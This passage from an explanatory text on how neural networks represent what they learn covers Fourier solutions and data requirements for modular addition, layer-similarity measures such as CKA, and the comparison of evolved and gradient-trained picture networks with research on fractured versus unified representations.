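He and colleagues examined what happens inside a single unit with one-hot inputs. Its random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the incoming weights and β its strength in the outgoing weights. Let D be twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase, so that D = 0 gives the doubled phase from the three-unit example. Early in training, a squaring unit follows

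dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

while D itself moves towards 0. A frequency grows fastest when its phases are already nearly aligned, and faster still as it gets stronger. No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies do not interfere with one another. They simply race.

Small initial differences determine which frequency dominates, because each frequency grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its strength. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, with strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, and each grows at a rate equal to its strength squared. When the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.02, so the first has gone from twice as strong to about fifty times as strong. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed twice as strong.

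In the trained network with 512 units, every unit ended up with one frequency and a doubled phase. All 11 frequencies occurred, and the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly, as they must be for the unwanted terms to cancel. The theorems cover less than the experiments, applying only to the early part of training on the full table, with squaring units and small, specially chosen starting weights.

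Similar results hold for operations other than addition. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation that can always be undone, such as combining rotations or rearrangements. Every finite group has basic building blocks called irreducible representations, which are the waves in the case of modular addition. They prove that, for almost all random starting weights, each squaring unit settles on one of these building blocks. If the order of the two inputs matters, the building blocks can be matrices instead of single numbers, and the unit keeps only a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind.

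### Deriving the waves from the data

All these analyses start by describing the weights as mixtures of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) started from the training data instead. For each value of a, they took the table that matches each b to its answer. In modular addition, this table shifts b by a places. When the weights are small, these tables largely determine the gradient. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Waves are the only patterns that all the shifts preserve in this way, so each frequency evolves separately. The same method predicted the frequencies that networks developed on an exclusive-or task.

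In this theory, weight decay sets a threshold. A unit's strongest frequency must take off before decay shrinks the unit to nothing. The researchers trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with random labels for a tenth of these:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, but gets no test pairs right |
| 0.0001 | Gets nearly everything right, including the random labels |
| 0.0005 | Follows the rule and ignores the random labels |
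| 0.001 | Does not learn |

In the second network, rule and exceptions coexist, so high test accuracy does not show that a network has stopped memorizing.

The theory also explains the odd observation that the error falls faster at first on randomly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones. In the correct table, each answer occurs only once for a given a, so a alone doesn't help predict the answer. Random labels repeat some answers for the same a by chance, which lets the network reduce its error using a alone.

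### A unit that doesn't settle on one frequency

Training on modular addition does not always drive a unit to a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved this for a network with a single ReLU unit trained on the full table without weight decay, for any prime p of at least 5.

Suppose the unit is initially on only for the pair a = 0 and b = 0, and its outgoing weight to the right answer is lower than its weights to all the others. Whenever the unit is on, it makes the right answer less likely, so training reduces its activation until it switches off. After that it receives no gradient, so its weights never change again. Its incoming weights are equal for every number except one. This pattern contains all frequencies equally, each with a share of 2/(p − 1), or one third for p = 7. An appendix developed with the AI model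 GPT-5.6 Sol adds a second case, in which the unit stays on and memorizes a single entry of the table, with the same equal shares.

The counterexample refutes the claim that every ReLU unit initially on for at least one pair will almost certainly end up with one frequency. It does not contradict He and colleagues' theorems, which concern squaring units with small starting weights, or the finding that networks with many units develop waves. One unit could not learn the whole table anyway. Memana proved that these outcomes have a probability above zero under random starting weights, but not that they are common. They probably aren't, because random weights typically turn a unit on for about half of the pairs, not just one. The question remains open for activation functions that never switch off completely.

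### How many pairs the network must see

The share of pairs used for training varies between studies. Nanda and colleagues used 30% for p = 113, Gromov used about half, and He and colleagues used 75% in their grokking experiment with p = 23. With too few pairs, a network memorizes and never generalizes. Near the limit, a little more data shortens training considerably. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. When they used around 25% to 30% of all pairs, each percentage point less data increased the typical training time by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would make training five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together and there is no grokking.

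*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that the number of training pairs must grow at least in proportion to p. The table has p² entries, so the required share of the table could shrink as p grows. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 3,800 training pairs, or about 34 for each possible answer.

Test scores in this task can overstate how well a network has generalized if it ignores the order of its two inputs, because memorizing 3 + 5 then also gives it the answer to 5 + 3. In He and colleagues' experiment, about 72% of the test pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order. While the network was still memorizing, it got those pairs right and failed on the rest.

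Other operations are much harder. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalize on x³ + xy² + y for p = 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. Adding many numbers instead of two is also difficult. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reports that, unless training favours easier examples, even the *training* error does not fall within a practical amount of computation.

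### Why this network is unusually easy to decode

In modular addition, all the numbers play the same role, and adding 1 to either input always moves the answer by one place. The standard tool for problems with this symmetry is the Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves. It reduces a unit's 113 incoming weights for one input to little more than a frequency, a strength and a phase.

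Without the transform, the weights would be hard to read. In a wave of frequency 42, neighbouring numbers are 134° apart, so the plotted weights jump up and down and look almost random. A list of the pairs that most activate the unit would not help much either, because the pairs would appear to have nothing in common.

Researchers can also run the network on every possible input and study the frequencies one at a time, because the frequencies hardly affect one another. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to this task. For sonar echoes or family trees, nobody knows in advance which transform would make the hidden units simple.

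## Whether networks that behave alike encode the same things

The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues decoded used five frequencies, but the task does not favour those five. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other and leaves the rule for addition intact. A network trained from another random seed could therefore give the same answers using different frequencies. Whether two such networks encode the same thing depends on whether the choice of frequencies counts as a difference.

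### What "the same" can mean

The table shows the hidden activation patterns of three networks that compute exclusive-or. In the first, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output unit adds the two. The second network is the first with its hidden units swapped, along with their weights. The third is Jurafsky and Martin's network, whose output unit subtracts twice the second hidden unit's value from the first's.

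| Input | First network | Units swapped | Jurafsky and Martin | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The first two networks differ only in the order of their units, which does not affect the output. A unit-by-unit comparison still fails to match them, because the first unit comes on only for the input 10 in one network and only for 01 in the other. These two units have a correlation of −0.33.

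A looser standard for whether two networks encode the same thing ignores rotations of their activation patterns as well as the order of their hidden units. The two household networks meet this standard because the distances between activation patterns are the same in both. Rotating the patterns doesn't change the next layer's weighted sums if that layer's weights are rotated in the same way.

An even looser standard treats two layers as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it flattens none. Any linear probe that works on one layer then has a counterpart that works equally well on the other, but the distances between patterns and the dominant features can be very different. With few inputs, this standard is too loose to be useful. In the network with the canary and the salmon, an invertible map can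 turn the four random patterns from before training into the four patterns from after it, so this standard would count the layer as unchanged by training.

Jurafsky and Martin's network differs from the first one by all three standards. It gives 01 and 10 the same hidden pattern but gives 00 and 11 different ones, while the first network does the opposite, so no function could recover either network's patterns from the other's. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible input, so a researcher could not tell them apart by testing their behaviour.

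### Matching units one to one

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, the difference can be undone by matching the units. The usual procedure is to run both networks on the same inputs, correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other, and pick the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. For the swapped exclusive-or network, this recovers the right pairs, with correlations of 1.

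Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 output categories, starting from different random weights. Each copy classified about 59% of new images correctly. They compared the one-to-one pairing with a freer one, in which each unit is paired with its best match even if that match is already paired with another unit. A unit whose partner differs between the two pairings has no clear counterpart of its own.

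Li and colleagues found that many units had close counterparts in the other networks, but some had none. Sometimes a small group of units in one network covered the same directions as a small group in another, although no single units matched. The researchers concluded that the networks used a mixture of local codes and slightly distributed ones. A label such as "edge detector" for one unit may therefore describe only the network it came from, even when other networks contain the same information. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had earlier found a similar pattern in their NETtalk networks, whose cluster trees agreed although their individual units did not.

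In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Liwei Wang and colleagues (2018) later looked for groups of units in one network that spanned the same directions as groups in another. They found the networks less similar than researchers had commonly assumed.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers and needs no matching. Let X hold the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y hold the second network's activations for the same inputs. The linear version is

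CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can also calculate it by taking the dot product of every pair of centred patterns within each network, which gives two tables, and then finding the cosine similarity between the tables. CKA ignores order, rotation and overall scale. It equals 1 for the first exclusive-or network and its swapped copy, and only 0.04 for the first network and Jurafsky and Martin's.

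Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues popularized centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random seeds and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer of another. The most similar layer by CKA was at the same depth 99.3% of the time. For measures based on canonical correlations, which are unaffected by most or all invertible linear maps of a layer's activations, the figure was at most about 15%.

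This success shows that the layers shared their main geometry, but they may still have differed in other information the networks used, because CKA depends heavily on the directions with the most variance. In the invented fruit network, for example, brightness varies the most, but the network doesn't use it. If the ripeness unit always outputs 0, the network can no longer sort the fruit, but the CKA between the intact layer and the broken one is still 0.99995.

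The opposite error, in which a measure rates equivalent networks as different, is just as easy to produce. Multiplying the ripeness unit's output by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every answer the same, but CKA falls to 0.02. Armenta ran a test of this kind on large image networks, altering their hidden units in ways that provably did not change the outputs. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value detected the exact equivalence. Measures that ignore all invertible linear maps would detect it in principle, but these measures can miss the effect of training.

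CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. For two layers of 100 unrelated random units, it is about 0.5 on 100 inputs and 0.01 on 10,000. A corrected version removes this bias.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody knows what a better hidden layer for the same outputs would look like in a large classifier. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a rare case where researchers have something to compare with.

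Each of their networks draws one picture. The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the full picture, as well as a picture for each hidden unit showing its activation at every position, so a researcher can see everything the unit does.

The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the networks that generated the parents, changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. They had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues examined three of the resulting networks, which generate pictures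 of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

For the second set, they rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one that does exactly the same computation. They kept its layers and activation functions but allowed connections between all units in neighbouring layers. They then randomised the weights and trained the network by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the network's picture looked the same as the original.

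The two skull networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Many units only carry an earlier value forward, and just 24 have patterns of their own. The trained network has far more distinct patterns, many of them irregular patchworks, and its skull image does not become symmetrical until the output.

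Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, with several separate pieces. They call it "entangled" because properties that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network comes close to their ideal, a "unified factored representation", which computes each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in much larger networks.

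### Changing one weight at a time

To compare the networks, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, changing a single weight distorted the picture. For example, weights that altered the apple's size also altered its stem.

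A one-dimensional picture shows how networks with identical outputs can respond so differently. Its brightness should equal the distance from the centre. One hypothetical network computes this distance with a single hidden unit. Another uses two hidden units, ReLU(x) for the right side and ReLU(−x) for the left. All outgoing weights are 1 in both networks.

| Network | Output at −1, 0 and 1 | After raising one outgoing weight to 1.5 |
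|---|---|---|
| One unit for both sides | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| One unit for each side | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1.5 |

The networks agree at every position, not just these three. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes the hypothesis that two representations can be equivalent on the observed outputs and still differ under intervention.

The example also shows why Kumar and colleagues expect the encoding to affect further learning. Suppose that the right edge should now have a brightness of 1.5, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights, using that one example. The first network brightens the left edge too, while the second changes only the right edge and would need another example to learn the left. The benefit of a shared unit therefore depends on whether later tasks keep the same regularities. It saves data if the new picture is still symmetrical, but is a disadvantage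 if only one side should change.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument about generalization. When training examples are scarce, a network with one shared mechanism can apply what it learned from other examples, while a network with separate mechanisms may be unable to. They expect the same problem to limit creativity, since drawing a new face requires knowing which parts of a face vary together. The weight changes fit these predictions, but the experiment did not train the two kinds of network on a new task and compare how fast they learned. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a more directly relevant forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley on whether unified representations resist forgetting.

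### Testing the objections

A single picture is an unusual task because each of its 65,536 pixels is a training example, which leaves the two networks nothing to generalize to. A network does not get a lower error by computing the symmetry once instead of twice. The result therefore shows that low error does not guarantee a unified hidden layer, but it does not show that a fractured one generalizes worse. On modular addition, ordinary gradient descent can also find a very regular solution, at least with the right amount of data. Kumar and colleagues say their results do not mean that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations.

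They suggest that training one network on many skulls might lead it to unify the two sides. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this idea in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, with discouraging results. When they trained one network on three pictures, the order they had obtained with single pictures disappeared. However, three different objects are a poor substitute for many skulls because they share fewer regularities.

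A second objection is that the evolved networks benefited from a long search in which people, who tend to like symmetry, chose the pictures. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues accept this and consider it part of the explanation. This explanation fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the order in which a network learns features affects how it represents them.

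The objection weakens any claim that evolution is better than gradient descent. In an earlier study, Woolley and Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, and it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. The extra size may be a sign of fractured representations, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. This could in principle separate the effect of human taste from that of open-ended search, but the paper set out to reproduce the conditions of the original search, not the quality of the hidden representations.

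The evolved network had all this help, but it still proves that an orderly solution exists among the weight settings that gradient descent was searching. It doesn't show how common such solutions are.

The third objection is that much of the evidence of order is visual, and the disorder might only reflect the choice of axes, since a rotation can hide a simple code. Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's layers along their principal components, which made them look slightly more orderly but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. The contrast also remained when they changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, and when they trained networks with only ReLU units. They chose the published weight changes to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the full set so that others could check the choice.

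Do and colleagues replace human judgement with a score. They add a fixed amount to each nonzero weight in turn and use a vision-language model to check whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it does. This makes comparisons repeatable, but the score can change when the network's organisation has not, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the network's function unchanged while altering the effect of adding a fixed amount to them. The score also counts a weight that does almost nothing as a success.

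### Can gradient descent find the orderly solution?

Follow-up studies suggest that gradient descent is not the only cause of the trained networks' disorder. Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomised the remaining weights and trained it again. Many hidden units became symmetrical, but the network was not as orderly as the original, so the wiring explains only part of the difference between the evolved and trained networks.

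They then looked for suitable wiring without copying it from an evolved network. Their method repeatedly removes one of any two units in the same layer that have nearly the same activation picture, then retrains what is left. In one case, this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures with the same number of weights, so having few connections was not enough. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a different number of layers for each picture and falling quickly on either side.

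Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, change the training objective but not the wiring. They add a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the main network's activations and then reconstructs them. The main network is trained both to reproduce the butterfly and to keep the reconstruction error low. In one version, the autoencoder must compress each hidden unit's picture into two numbers, which is much easier if the picture is regular.

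The successful networks had more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary training produced. Results varied with the random seed, and some networks failed to draw the butterfly properly. The penalty pushes training toward regular-looking units, so finding them is little evidence that they help.

Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible questions. With weight decay alone, the networks typically needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Penalties on the hidden units reduced this to 31,000 or 48,000 steps, depending on the version. Penalties on the attention weights, which control how a transformer combines the symbols in a question, reduced it to 8,000 or 13,000.

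Part of the gain did not come from learning what regular activations look like. When the autoencoder in the hidden-unit penalty kept its random starting weights, the penalty still reduced the time to generalize to 41,000 steps, compared with 31,000 when the autoencoder was trained. The experiment also measured only how soon networks generalized, so it did not test whether their representations were unified in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

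Researchers disagree about how disordered ordinary networks are. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, *Neural networks are already clean*, as suggesting that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They also concede that a representation people can't interpret is not necessarily bad, and they found some symmetrical units in their conventionally trained butterfly network.

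The orderly networks also differed from one another. With one version of the penalty, the butterfly network had many nearly identical symmetrical units, while with another, many units emphasised the butterfly's main shape. Neither looked like the evolved original, so even a network with a readable hidden layer may be only one of several orderly solutions to its task.
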